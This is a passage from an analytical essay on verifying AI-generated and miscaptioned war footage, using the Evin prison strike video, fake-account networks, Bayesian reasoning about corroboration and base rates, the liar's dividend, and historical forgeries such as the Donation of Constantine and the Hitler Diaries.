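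Farid concluded that someone had probably given the photograph to an image-to-video generator. Other details fit this explanation. A door's straight lines wobble, a label in the corner reads "CAMERA 07" in English, and CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* mentions an incorrect sign above the door. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) traces the source image to a 2021 article, but DW and GetReal found it in 2023 coverage.

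So context exposed the fake, even though the place and event, which newsrooms usually check first, both matched. The season was wrong, and the fake was too similar to the old photograph. Two pictures taken more than two years apart shouldn't show the same bare twigs.

The fake also misled people about a real attack. Alimardani and Gregory point out that it shows a clean, precise strike on a prison gate. The actual attack destroyed the visitors' information building beside the gate, and bombs also hit the medical clinic and the visitation hall during visiting hours.

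### The accounts that spread it

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigated how the clip spread. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) describe a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which they call PRISONBREAK, that urged Iranians to revolt. One of the accounts posted the gate video at 12:05, a minute before the first apparently genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X.

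| Tehran time, 23 June 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A network account first mentions an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05 | A network account posts the gate video |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine aftermath video appears on X |
| 12:09 | A network account claims to have heard the blasts; a linked account posts an AI video of the prison burning |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
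| 12:36 | The network starts urging people to go to Evin and free the prisoners |

Anyone following these accounts that day would have seen a video of the blast, another of the fire, and people who said they had heard the explosions. It all seemed consistent, and genuine footage of smoke over the prison soon made it more believable.

Fittarelli and colleagues think the timing suggests a planned operation whose operators knew of the attack in advance. They say they can't attribute the network conclusively, but they think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran it. They rate the likelihood of American involvement as medium-high and that of another government's involvement as low.

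The timing of the gate video is weaker evidence of advance knowledge than it first appears. The strikes had begun 48 minutes earlier, and someone with a photograph and an image-to-video tool could make six seconds of footage in less time. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional group could conceivably have worked this fast without advance notice. Posts from before the attack are better evidence, because fast work cannot explain them. *In Mideast, The Warfare Goes Online* (Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon, 2025) reports that hours before the bombing, messages in Persian foreshadowed it and urged Iranians to come and free the prisoners.

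It is also uncertain whether the network made the clip. GetReal traced the earliest version to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society". If that post came first, the X account may have copied it. Saar shared the video, but that doesn't show who made it, since a minister might well share a flattering clip he had come across.

### The street in Tajrish

The other video, on which fact-checkers and WITNESS's detection experts reached different conclusions, shows the strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish. According to the Reuters Institute article, Iranian state media circulated it on 15 June, the day of the strike, but reports from early July describe it as new. The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) reports that state television aired it on Thursday 3 July, and Sinaiee's *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* (2025)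 reports that it was released on social media the same day.

This 18-day difference affects how much the matching evidence proves. BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) says the BBC confirmed the video by comparing it with images of the destruction on the day of the attack and of the repairs a few days later. The 12-second clip matches these images. It shows one explosion in a building and another in the road, about a second apart. The second blast broke a water main, and earlier videos had already shown the flooding.

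By July, though, a forger could also have seen many of those images. A match with published pictures is therefore weaker evidence for a clip released on 3 July than for one released within minutes of the strike. The repair images, which had been sent to the BBC, would be more useful if nobody had published them.

The forensic evidence against the video also has problems. Filming a monitor hides the traces detectors rely on, and *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) points out that many detectors are built to analyse faces and work poorly on explosions. Farid, who doubted the Evin clip, found no conclusive sign of fakery in this one, and neither did BBC Verify.

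The Tajrish video is probably a real recording. WITNESS's experts pointed to blurring and odd movement, but not to an earlier picture from which someone could have made the clip. Such a picture was the most damaging evidence in the Evin case. A small edit is still possible, and a higher-quality copy that a journalist later published offers a way to test for one. If the blur came from filming a screen, it should be weaker or absent in that copy, while any redrawing of the motorcycles should be easier to see.

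### What a confirmed event lends to a clip

Confirming that an event happened rules out only fakes that depict invented events. How much this helps depends on how often forgers invent events rather than embellish real ones.

Suppose every genuine clip of a strike shows a strike that other evidence confirms. Suppose also that 10 percent of fakes embellish a confirmed strike, while the other 90 percent show invented strikes, of which 5 percent happen to match a confirmed one. The share of fakes that pass the check is then

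0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.145, or about 7. If 80 percent of fakes embellish real strikes, the share that pass rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81, and the ratio drops to about 1.2. These figures are invented, but the second case is closer to what investigators faced at Evin. Confirming the attack left them with almost the same doubt about the video as before.

The same applies to place. In March 2026, NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* reported that the sign at a clinic entrance and many other details in the video matched the site. These matches are good evidence of where the scene is set, but the political dispute was over who fired the missile, because President Trump had blamed Iran. A forger working from a photograph of the compound would get the sign right whatever missile he added. An expert told NPR that the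 missile did not look like any known Iranian design, and a fragment recovered from the site would be a better check on that than more matching details would be.

Corroboration is evidence that the footage itself is genuine when it confirms details a forger could not have known. For example, a clip posted five minutes after a strike might show a white van thrown against a wall, and a photographer who arrives an hour later might find the van there. If 90 percent of genuine clips and 2 percent of fakes would pass this test, the likelihood ratio is 45. But if the clip appeared two weeks after the photograph, a careful forger could have copied the van's position from it. If 70 percent of fakes then passed, the ratio would be only about 1.3.

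A genuine clip also doesn't show that the clips beside it are genuine. The British fact-checkers Full Fact examined a compilation of supposed CCTV footage of Israeli strikes on Iran. Two experts thought the third clip, in which a uniformed man runs across a room before an explosion, was probably real, but other clips looked AI-generated. An investigator who confirmed only the third clip and then accepted the whole compilation would have accepted footage that was probably fake.

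### When several sources count as one

Agreement among sources suggests that a claim is true if the sources are independent, because several sources are unlikely to make the same mistake separately. Sources that copied from the same place will all repeat any mistake it contained.

Suppose *n* sources report that a missile hit a clinic. Assume that each source would always report a real strike, and that if there was no strike, each would report one with probability *f*. There is a probability *c* that all the sources share one origin, such as a single Telegram post.

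If the claim is false and the sources share an origin, one error is enough to mislead them all, and this has probability *f*. If they are independent, each must go wrong separately, and the probability is *f* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *fⁿ*. Weighting the two cases by how likely they are gives the probability that every source supports a false claim:

joint false support = *cf* + (1 − *c*)*fⁿ*

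Since all the sources would report a real strike, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this figure. With *f* = 0.1, the results are:

| Number of sources | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 53 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 92 | 19.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 billion | almost 100 | almost 20 | 10 |

Two fully independent sources give a ratio of 100. If they have an even chance of sharing an origin, the ratio is about 18, and adding more sources cannot raise it above 20. This limit is 1/(*cf*), because extra sources reduce only the second term of the formula.

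An investigator with two sources and a *c* of 0.5 therefore gains very little by finding eight more like them. She gains much more by learning where the two got their information. If that brings *c* down to 0.1, the ratio rises from 18 to 53. No real set of ten sources justifies the table's figure of 10 billion, which assumes *c* is zero, because there is always some chance that the sources share an origin nobody has noticed.

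Strictly, *c* is the probability of a shared origin if the claim is false. It is high for an elaborate fabrication, since ten people rarely invent the same story separately. It may be lower for honest mistakes, such as several residents taking a gas explosion for a missile, although the same bang can mislead them all even if they never speak to one another.

The *Times*, the BBC and ARD all relied on the same six seconds of footage from Evin, and none of them had filmed the gate themselves, so together they counted as no more than one source.

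The evidence for the attack itself was much more independent. Human Rights Watch used satellite images, heat sensor data, videos and interviews with 22 people. Thick smoke could make a satellite image misleading without affecting what a prisoner inside the building experienced, and a prisoner's lie would not change the heat sensor readings. Israel and Iran were at war and disagreed about almost everything else, but both said that Israel had struck the prison.

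Amnesty International also confirmed the strikes, using video, satellite images and interviews. Its confirmation adds less than an investigation with entirely separate evidence would, because two organisations that study the same recording can both be misled by it. Their interviews are more valuable if they spoke to different people.

### What philosophers have shown about agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied this problem because some of them think beliefs can support one another by fitting together, without resting on beliefs that are certain on their own. They test this idea by asking whether agreement among several unreliable witnesses makes their story credible.

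Erik Olsson argues in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement among witnesses makes a claim more probable only if the witnesses are somewhat independent and each is somewhat credible alone. The formula gives the same result. If *f* = 1, each source would report the strike whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for any number of sources. Fifty accounts that would have called the attack on Evin a triumph in any case therefore provide no more evidence than one such account.

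When both conditions hold, agreement can be strong evidence. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model an unreliable witness as someone whose answer has no connection with the truth. Suppose two residents, interviewed separately, say which of ten parked cars a missile hit. Each has a 50 percent chance of knowing and otherwise picks a car at random. If one resident names the blue car, there is a 55 percent chance that she is right, but if both name it, the chance rises to about 93 percent.

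With 100 cars, one resident's answer would be right only about half the time, but an answer that two residents agreed on would be right about 99 percent of the time, because two people guessing at random would rarely choose the same car. This is why an unusual detail in two independent accounts is stronger evidence than a detail that anyone could guess. Agreement also makes each witness look more reliable.

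This reasoning depends on liars giving different answers, which they won't do if they share a script. If someone has told both residents to name the blue car, they will agree whether there are ten cars or 100. Very specific agreement can therefore be evidence of truth or of copying, and an investigator has to find out which. The missing tiles and bare shrubs connected the Evin video to the 2023 photograph because they were too specific to recur by chance.

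Olsson proved, as did Bovens and Hartmann, that no measure of how well reports fit together can guarantee that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true. This holds even when the sources are independent and equally reliable, because the probability that the reports are true also depends on how likely the story was to begin with and how reliable the sources are. So even when every clip in a story supports the next, the story still needs checking at its sources.

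### Signs of a shared origin

Two recordings from different positions show nearby objects shifted against the background. A lamp post that hides a doorway in one view will stand to the side of it in another. If every object lines up in the same way throughout, the "second angle" is probably a crop of the first recording. The clips will then synchronise perfectly, but only because they come from the same recording.

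Fittarelli and colleagues found three examples of this in the network's posts. Accounts claimed to have filmed neighbours chanting against Iran's leader, but unrelated accounts had posted the same videos up to a week earlier. In one pair the later copy had a tighter crop and stronger colours, yet the roof, the light, the foliage and an antenna matched.

Sound can reveal copying when the picture doesn't. Another of the network's videos seemed to show a different neighbourhood, but its chanting was a shortened version of the sound from a video that Voice of America's Persian service had posted. The picture looped several times while the sound continued. Someone who took the two videos as evidence of separate protests would have counted the same crowd twice.

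Accounts can also share an operator without sharing a clip. The PRISONBREAK accounts had several features in common:

- Nearly all of them dated from 2023, but 99.5 percent of their posts came after January 2025.
- About half had registered with the same unusual email domain.
- They posted mostly during Middle Eastern working hours, and at least 75 percent of their posts came from X's web version rather than its phone apps.
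- They used identical strings of hashtags.

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Many people post from a desk, and supporters of a cause copy its hashtags. The email domain is harder to explain innocently because it was uncommon and half the network used it. An investigator still shouldn't multiply the signs' probabilities as if they were independent, since one office with fixed hours and desktop computers would produce several of them at once.

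Paid promotion can link accounts that have different owners. The account that posted the burning prison video, @TelAviv_Tehran, openly used an AI-generated reporter. Fittarelli and colleagues examined 83 accounts that had reshared one of its posts and found that 70 looked like accounts that sell engagement. All 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. The same people may have run @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK, or both may have bought promotion from the same seller. The researchers have only medium confidence that the two were coordinated, which seems right.

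The investigator traces each news report back to whoever saw the event or holds the original recording, and counts reports that trace back to the same post by a minister as one. She can ask witnesses about something the viral clip doesn't show. The fake Evin video showed a single explosion at the gate, but the real attack lasted an hour and hit many parts of the compound. Someone who was nearby should be able to describe more than one blast, but someone who had only watched the clip might not.

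### When there is nothing to compare

All of this requires other recordings, and governments can stop people from sharing them. Iran had imposed a near-total internet blackout by 18 June 2025, five days into the war, and some connections returned on 21 June. Alimardani and Gregory write that in the meantime most Iranians had little to rely on except state news, which played down the damage.

By contrast, the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh found no old pictures passed off as new on 13 June, the first day of the war, though it had expected them because they had appeared in earlier crises. Factnameh's *The First AI War* attributes this to the amount of authentic footage Iranians had posted, which left no gap for old images to fill. Instead, people wrongly called real photographs fake. This is one group's experience over one day, and plentiful footage doesn't always prevent fabrication.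 AI videos of a ruined Tel Aviv spread soon after Iran fired back, even though the city was still online.

A blackout reduces genuine footage more than fake footage, because a forger abroad can keep posting. Suppose that normally a second recording turns up for 90 percent of real strikes in a city and 5 percent of invented ones. Finding a second recording then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of a real strike. The ratio for finding none is about 0.1, so the lack of a second recording is good evidence that the strike was invented.

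Suppose a blackout cuts the chance of a second recording to 10 percent for real strikes and leaves it at 5 percent for invented ones. Finding a second recording then has a likelihood ratio of only 2. Not finding one has a ratio of about 0.95, which is almost no evidence. Investigators find it harder to confirm real events and lose one of their best reasons for rejecting false ones.

Iran cut the internet again during its crackdown on protests in January 2026. Ajam Media Collective's *Kahrizak, 720×480* (2026) describes footage leaving the country in bursts over unstable Starlink satellite connections. Al-Monitor's *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found seven AI-generated videos of the protests, made by both supporters and opponents of the government, with about 3.5 million views in total.

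One fake video of the Iran protests showed protesters putting up a sign for "Trump Street". The National's *Fake AI videos of Iran protests fill void left by internet shutdown* (2026) notes that the broadcaster Iran International had reported one genuine case of protesters doing this. Someone who checked only whether protesters had ever renamed a street after Trump would have found support for a fake video.

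Gaza has lost independent sources for several reasons. Israel barred foreign reporters from entering independently after the war began in October 2023, phone and internet networks failed repeatedly, and many of the local journalists who could have filmed a second angle were killed. The semi-closed channels that Forensic Architecture relies on there can supply footage that would otherwise never get out, but they raise *c*, because two clips from one group may come from the same person.

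In mid-January 2026 Vahid Online, an activist who publishes videos that Iranians send him, posted a 16-minute recording from the Kahrizak morgue near Tehran. ASL19's *Step-by-Step Analysis of the Kahrizak Forensic Video* (2026) follows the narrator through a warehouse, a cold storage building, a covered car park and a yard, with an aerial view for reference. Even when synthetic video can't be told from real, investigators can still check a recording like this against a map, and a long walk through connected spaces gives them many points where a fabrication could contradict it.

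Vahid Online also posted three shorter clips of the morgue, filmed at night. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Verified footage shows graphic scenes as bodies processed in Tehran morgue* (2026) compares them with footage its team had already verified. The brickwork, a blue sheet, the logo on the body bags and a bare tree beside a truck all matched. A man working at the truck's doors wore the same grey trousers and dark jacket in both recordings of the truck. Spotlight concluded that the clips were real and that those two recordings probably came from the same day, but said it couldn't verify the sound.

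These matches are good evidence, though a forger who had the earlier footage could have copied the sheet, the tree and the jacket. The clips all came out of Iran through Vahid Online, but they may not share an origin, because different people may have sent them to him. To find out, an investigator would have to ask him who filmed each one, and he might have to withhold the names to protect those people.

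## What base rates can and cannot settle

An investigator who can't find out who filmed a morgue clip still has to decide how much to doubt it. She can consider the base rate, which is the share of similar clips that turn out to be fake. This share determines the prior odds in Bayes' rule.

### The same result in different settings

If a detector is right 90 percent of the time on both real and fake clips, and 10 of 1,000 clips are fake, it flags 9 of the fakes and 99 of the 990 real clips. Only 9 of the 108 flags, or about 8 percent, are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 clips are fake, the same detector flags 450 fakes and 50 real clips, and 90 percent of its flags are correct.

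The detector is the same in both feeds, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 in each (90 percent divided by 10 percent), but the prior odds of a fake are 1 to 99 in one feed and even in the other.

| Share of items that are fake | "Fake" results that are correct | "Real" results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

The last column matters as much as the middle one, because when nine in ten items are fake, half of the items this detector labels real are fake.

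A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two independent flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 81, which in the 1 percent feed gives odds of 81 to 99 that the clip is fake, so it is still slightly more likely to be real. Detectors trained on similar pictures will share some mistakes, so a second flag from such a detector adds less.

The same arithmetic shows why nobody should read the share of flagged items as the share of fakes. If a proportion *p* of items is fake, this detector flags

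0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

When 1 percent of a feed is fake, the detector flags almost 11 percent of it, so reporting the flagged share as the amount of AI content would overstate it more than tenfold. Solving for *p*, the share of fakes, corrects the error: if the detector flags 18 percent of a feed, *p* is (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8, or 10 percent. But the correction depends on knowing the detector's error rates on that feed. If it wrongly flags 15 percent of real clips there, rather than 10, *p* drops to 4 percent.

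### Choosing the reference class

To use a base rate, the investigator has to decide which other clips to group hers with, which is known as the reference class problem. For example, a video of an explosion might appear on X forty minutes after the first reports of an air strike. It belongs with everything people post in the first hour of a war, when forgers and people recycling old footage are busy and little genuine material may be out. It also belongs with bystanders' phone videos, and with the other posts from its account, which has shown the same neighbourhood for six years. Each of these groups has its own share of fakes.

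Complete fabrications should be rarer in police body camera footage than in an open feed, because an outsider would find it hard to slip a generated file into the department's storage. The department can still choose which minutes to release, however. The American government's AI-altered picture of an arrested woman also showed that images from official sources aren't always authentic.

A narrower class usually fits the clip better but contains fewer cases to count. If an account's 20 earlier clips all turned out to be real, its true share of fakes could still be as high as about 14 percent. The narrowest class contains only the clip in question, and its base rate is what the investigator is trying to find out. No formula determines how narrow the class should be, so a sensible practice is to use the narrowest one with a decent count, then check whether a neighbouring class changes the conclusion.

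A fact-checker also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If she chose "clips from new anonymous accounts" as the class, the base rate already reflects the account's age, so she can't treat it as further evidence that the clip is fake. The right class also depends on how the clip reached her. If a colleague forwarded it because it looked odd, it belongs with other clips that looked odd, and a larger share of those will be fake.

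### What fact-checkers have counted

Each month, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) sends a questionnaire to more than 70 fact-checking organisations and counts the articles they published, as its *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) explains. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) gives the figures for September 2026, from 35 organisations in the EU and Norway. *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), from EDMO's German-Austrian branch, GADMO, gives those for December 2025, when AI's share reached what was then a record.

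Henk van Ess's detection service, Image Whisperer, also compiles counts from a worldwide sample of fact-checked claims. Its *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers the year to 21 April, and its *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers May.

| Sample | Period | Items involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks in the EU and Norway | December 2025 | 252 of 1,605 | 16% |
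| Fact-checks in the EU and Norway | June 2026 | 210 of 1,361 | 15% |
| Fact-checks in the EU and Norway | September 2026 | 235 of 1,525 | 15% |
| Fact-checked claims worldwide | 1 January to 21 April 2026 | 683 of 2,189 | 31% |
| Fact-checked claims worldwide | May 2026 | 94 of 379 | 25% |

AI-generated content makes up "nearly a quarter" of everything the British group Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. Its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports both counts but warns that they are not a rigorous measurement.

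These shares change with the news. EDMO's figure rose four percentage points between May and June 2026, which EDMO attributes largely to a craze for AI-generated videos of fans at the football World Cup. A share can also fall because another kind of falsehood has become more common. In August, after a migration crisis in Ceuta, the share of articles about immigration rose to about 22 percent, and AI's share dropped.

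The counts also include false claims that involve no picture. Invented text was the most common type of claim in Image Whisperer's sample. If half of EDMO's September articles concerned images, video or audio, and that half included all of the AI cases, AI would account for about 31 percent of it.

For the same reason, the other 85 percent isn't all real footage with false captions. The evidence comparing miscaptioned footage with generated footage is more limited. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites empirical studies that found misleading context was still the most common form of visual misinformation, even as AI-generated material rose quickly. Full Fact's 2026 annual report found that misleading use of genuine information was more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), though that finding covers more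 than images. So an investigator examining a false clip should probably still suspect an old video before a generated one.

None of these counts gives the base rate for a clip that nobody has checked. Fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading and look doubtful, so their counts approximate the share of false claims that involve AI. To estimate the share of AI clips in a feed, an investigator also needs to know how much of the feed is false. If 10 percent of the clips are false and AI accounts for 15 percent of those, 1.5 percent of all the clips are AI-made. If 60 percent are false and AI's share of those stays the same, 9 percent of all the clips are AI-made. Courts have no better figure, since a survey of federal judges counted challenges to recordings, not how many recordings were fake.

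A sample can also be useful without measuring prevalence. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, which Full Fact studied with the University of Westminster. Every item involved AI, so the sample can't show how common AI is, but it does show how much the items' potential for harm varied. Of the 112, 46 had real potential to cause specific harms and 66 had little or none.

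Fact-checkers can count only the fakes they recognise, so they record a fake that fools everyone as a real video. As generators improve, the recorded share of fakes could stay level while the true share rises.

### The first photograph of a major event

After the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026, EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, wrote that the first picture to appear after big news breaks is now "more likely to be fake than real". It based this on one case, the synthetic picture of Nicolás Maduro under guard, and gave no count of fake and real pictures.

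A single case can't support a claim about most events. Even if only one major event in 20 began with a fake photograph, one would soon come along, and a newsletter about verification would naturally cover it. To test the claim properly, researchers would choose a set of events in advance by a rule, such as every story that led the main news agencies for a day, then find the earliest picture of each and check it once better evidence was available.

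The tallies from the raid itself do not help either. NewsGuard identified seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos, with more than 14 million views on X in under two days, according to The Standard's *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture*, but that tally does not include a count of genuine pictures. Some of the false material did not involve AI. One picture that supposedly showed a soldier posing with Maduro was a 2003 photograph of the captured Saddam Hussein, and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) describes President Trump sharing videos that he wrongly said showed Venezuelans celebrating.

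"Major events" is too wide a class to have one useful base rate. Whether anyone independent could have had a camera there is a better guide. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) noted at the time that the government had released no picture of Maduro in custody when Trump announced the capture. Soldiers held him and no bystander could photograph him, so almost any picture of him in custody that circulated in those hours had to be false. At Evin, too, the fake gate video seems to have reached X just before any genuine footage of the aftermath. But when agents shot Alex Pretti on a Minneapolis street three weeks after Maduro's capture, at least five people were already filming.

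### How much information a video carries

Fakes that never appear in a feed can matter too, if people have reason to expect them. When Don Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes make videos less informative, he relies on a definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who holds that a signal carries information about something by changing its probability. In bits, the amount is

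information = log₂ (probability after the signal / probability before it)

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a minister took a bribe, and a 50 percent chance that a video showing it will surface if he did. While fakes are hard to make, the chance that such a video surfaces about an innocent minister is only 0.1 percent. Seeing the video raises the probability of a bribe from 10 to 98 percent, which is 3.3 bits. If fakes become easy to make and that 0.1 percent chance rises to 10 percent, the video raises the probability to only 36 percent, or 1.8 bits. If it rises to 50 percent, the video carries no information because it is equally likely to surface whether or not he took the bribe.

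The video may be genuine in each of these cases, but it carries less information because a fake could more easily have appeared in its place. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) attributes people's trust in video partly to how slow and expensive it was to fake. *Real Fakes*, by the philosopher Harris, argues that fakes may deprive people of knowledge even when their beliefs remain true. A viewer might correctly believe a genuine video but lack good enough grounds to do so.

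In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga dispute Fallis's pessimism. One possible reply to Fallis is that every video comes from a particular source, and fakes are more common in some sources than in others. If the 10 percent figure applies to anonymous posts, and only 0.1 percent of what a broadcaster's own crew films is fake, the broadcaster's video still carries 3.3 bits of information. The average across all videos falls because the least reliable sources become less reliable.

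This reply seems right, but the loss of information still falls on the people least able to bear it. A bystander with no reputation posts a recording that belongs to a class where fakes are common. If others filmed the same event, as happened in Minneapolis, their recordings can restore some of the lost information, but a lone witness has no other recordings to rely on.

### The liar's dividend

Anyone caught on a genuine recording can point out that many recordings are fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the resulting advantage the liar's dividend. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012". If he had, that was a reason to check the pictures, but it didn't show that any particular one was false.

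A denial by itself is weak evidence, because guilty people deny things too. If 95 percent of politicians would call a fake video of themselves fake, and 80 percent would say the same of a genuine one, a denial favours "fake" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

Whether the tactic works on voters is a separate question. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They told participants about real scandals involving American politicians, then gave some of them a made-up response from the politician. In some versions he called the story fake news or a deepfake and stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In others he blamed his opponents, to rally his supporters. The researchers compared these claims with an apology, a plain denial and silence. All five experiments used written reports of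 the scandals, with 11,820 participants, and two also used video, with 3,467.

The false claims about written reports raised support for the politician among voters of different parties. They raised it more than an apology or silence did, and at least as much as a plain denial, but a fact-check could eliminate the gain. The claims mostly failed against video, although in one experiment blaming opponents helped to discredit a filmed scandal.

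Participants who became more supportive did not consistently become less likely to believe the scandal, and their general trust in the media hardly changed. If the liar's dividend came only from people recalculating the odds that a story was fake, belief should have fallen along with blame. Some supporters may have wanted to stay loyal and used the base rate of fakes as a reason.

The result for video is reassuring, but Schiff and colleagues published it in February 2024, when viewers had less reason to suspect a clip. Fallis's argument implies that video should protect less well against false denials as convincing fakes become common. A more recent experiment, *Synthetic Realities* (2026), didn't test politicians' denials, but it gives some cause for concern because viewers called 36 percent of the authentic clips AI-generated. If people doubted real clips at that rate in a feed with 5 percent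 fakes, about 87 percent of the clips they called AI-generated would be real, even if they caught every fake.

People probably doubt recordings less when they are just scrolling. *Synthetic Realities* links the doubt to participants' knowing that some clips might be AI-generated. But a politician who calls a recording a deepfake makes his audience aware of that possibility too.

### When a base rate should move a judgement

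A base rate matters most when there is little other evidence. Suppose one editor has a clip from a war feed where 20 percent of clips are genuine, and another has a similar clip from a class where 90 percent are. If each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the first should put the chance that her clip is genuine at 33 percent and the second at 95 percent. If each instead finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, such as several independent recordings of the same moment, the base rate hardly matters, because the chances rise to 99.6 and 99.99 percent.

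Base rates are useful for sorting clips. An editor with 300 incoming clips and two people to check them can use rough rates to decide which clips to look at first, and whether to spend an hour checking one that a detector has flagged. She will make mistakes, but over hundreds of clips she will make fewer than if she ignored the rates, and a later check can correct many of them.

The base rate is not enough to verify a single clip that could identify an army as responsible for a massacre. In an archive of 1,000 clips with 10 fakes, each clip, including each fake, is 99 percent likely to be genuine on the base rate alone. An investigator who relied on that figure would accept all 10 fakes, because she would reason the same way about a fake as about a genuine clip.

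Lotteries raise a similar puzzle. Someone who holds one of a million tickets has almost certainly lost, yet many philosophers deny that she knows this before she hears the result. Duncan Pritchard explains this by saying that knowledge depends on how easily a belief could have been wrong, rather than on how probable the error was. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that he can't then defend the view that people still learn from videos by saying that sophisticated deepfakes are improbable, because this would undo his account of the lottery, where improbability of error wasn't enough for knowledge.

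Forgers create a more practical problem because they can choose which class their work appears to belong to. If newsrooms accept clips from long-standing local accounts with little checking, a forger has a reason to buy or hack such an account. The low forgery rate measured for these accounts last year then no longer applies to the clip being checked.

A high base rate can't settle a case either. In March 2026, an X user claimed that Erfan Kouchari's photographs of the strike on Niloofar Square were AI-generated. Kouchari worked for a state-affiliated outlet, and many people online already distrusted Iranian state media. According to anlen and Alimardani, he posted his original and edited versions side by side, wrote that he didn't expect this to persuade his accusers, and later deleted the post. Hamid Vakili, whose pictures supported the originals, supplied the same photo agency, so the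 two men weren't fully independent. Still, anyone could compare their pictures detail by detail. Distrust of state media was a good reason to make that comparison, but it didn't justify ignoring the result.

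## What past forgeries show about faked provenance

A forger who buys an old local account gets a history that someone else built. Forgers of documents and paintings did much the same long before social media, so their cases can test the idea behind contextual verification that context is harder to fake than content.

Christopher Jones, a classicist at Harvard, wrote in 2015 that "perhaps the hardest thing of all to forge is provenance". In *El increíble cuento de la mujer de Jesucristo*, a reposting of his *Atlantic* article about a disputed papyrus, the journalist Sabar (2016) explains why Jones might be right. Anyone with suitable materials can make a convincing manuscript, but faking its past means rewriting real sales, dates and places, often recent ones. Forensic specialists had told Sabar, however, that anyone skilled enough to fake an ancient papyrus would have no trouble faking a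 few modern ownership papers.

### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a decree, supposedly from the early fourth century, in which the emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester I and his successors authority over Rome and the western half of the empire. Most historians date it to the eighth century.

The forger attached the gift to a legend people already knew, in which Sylvester cured Constantine of leprosy and baptised him. The gift also fitted some real history, since Constantine favoured the Church and moved his capital east. In the ninth century, compilers copied the decree into a collection of Church law that mixed real texts with forged ones. It later entered the standard legal textbook of the medieval Church, where lawyers would find it among genuine laws.

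Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, attacked the Donation of Constantine in 1440. The decree lists "satraps" among Rome's dignitaries, but this was a title for Persian governors that Roman officials of Constantine's time did not use. It also ranks Constantinople among the great seats of the Church, though Constantine had not yet founded the city at the decree's supposed date. Valla also argued that if the popes had really ruled the West, there should be coins bearing their names and accounts of the handover by historians of the time, but he knew of neither.

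Valla worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting the pope over Naples, so Valla had a motive to discredit the decree. That doesn't weaken his case much, because other scholars could check the Latin and the dates. He had no original to examine, but his arguments worked on any copy. The forgery had lasted about 700 years, partly because few people in that time both knew enough classical Latin to notice the mistakes and wanted to look for them.

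### The Hitler Diaries

On 22 April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Adolf Hitler's diaries. It had paid 9.3 million marks for 62 volumes, according to *Stern Presents Hitler's Diaries* from German History in Documents and Images. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged them and sold them through a *Stern* reporter, Gerd Heidemann.

The story of the Hitler diaries' origin began with a real plane crash. In April 1945, a transport aircraft carrying some of Hitler's papers out of Berlin went down in flames, according to Harris's *Selling Hitler*. Kujau claimed that the diaries had survived the crash and that a general was smuggling them out of East Germany. Heidemann refused to name his supplier to his editors, saying it would put people in danger, and they let him keep the secret.

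*Stern* had the handwriting checked. In May 1982 police examiners in Rhineland-Palatinate concluded that some loose pages seemed to be Hitler's, and two foreign experts agreed. One of them, Max Frei-Sulzer, wrote in a report that there could be "no doubt" (quoted in HuffPost).

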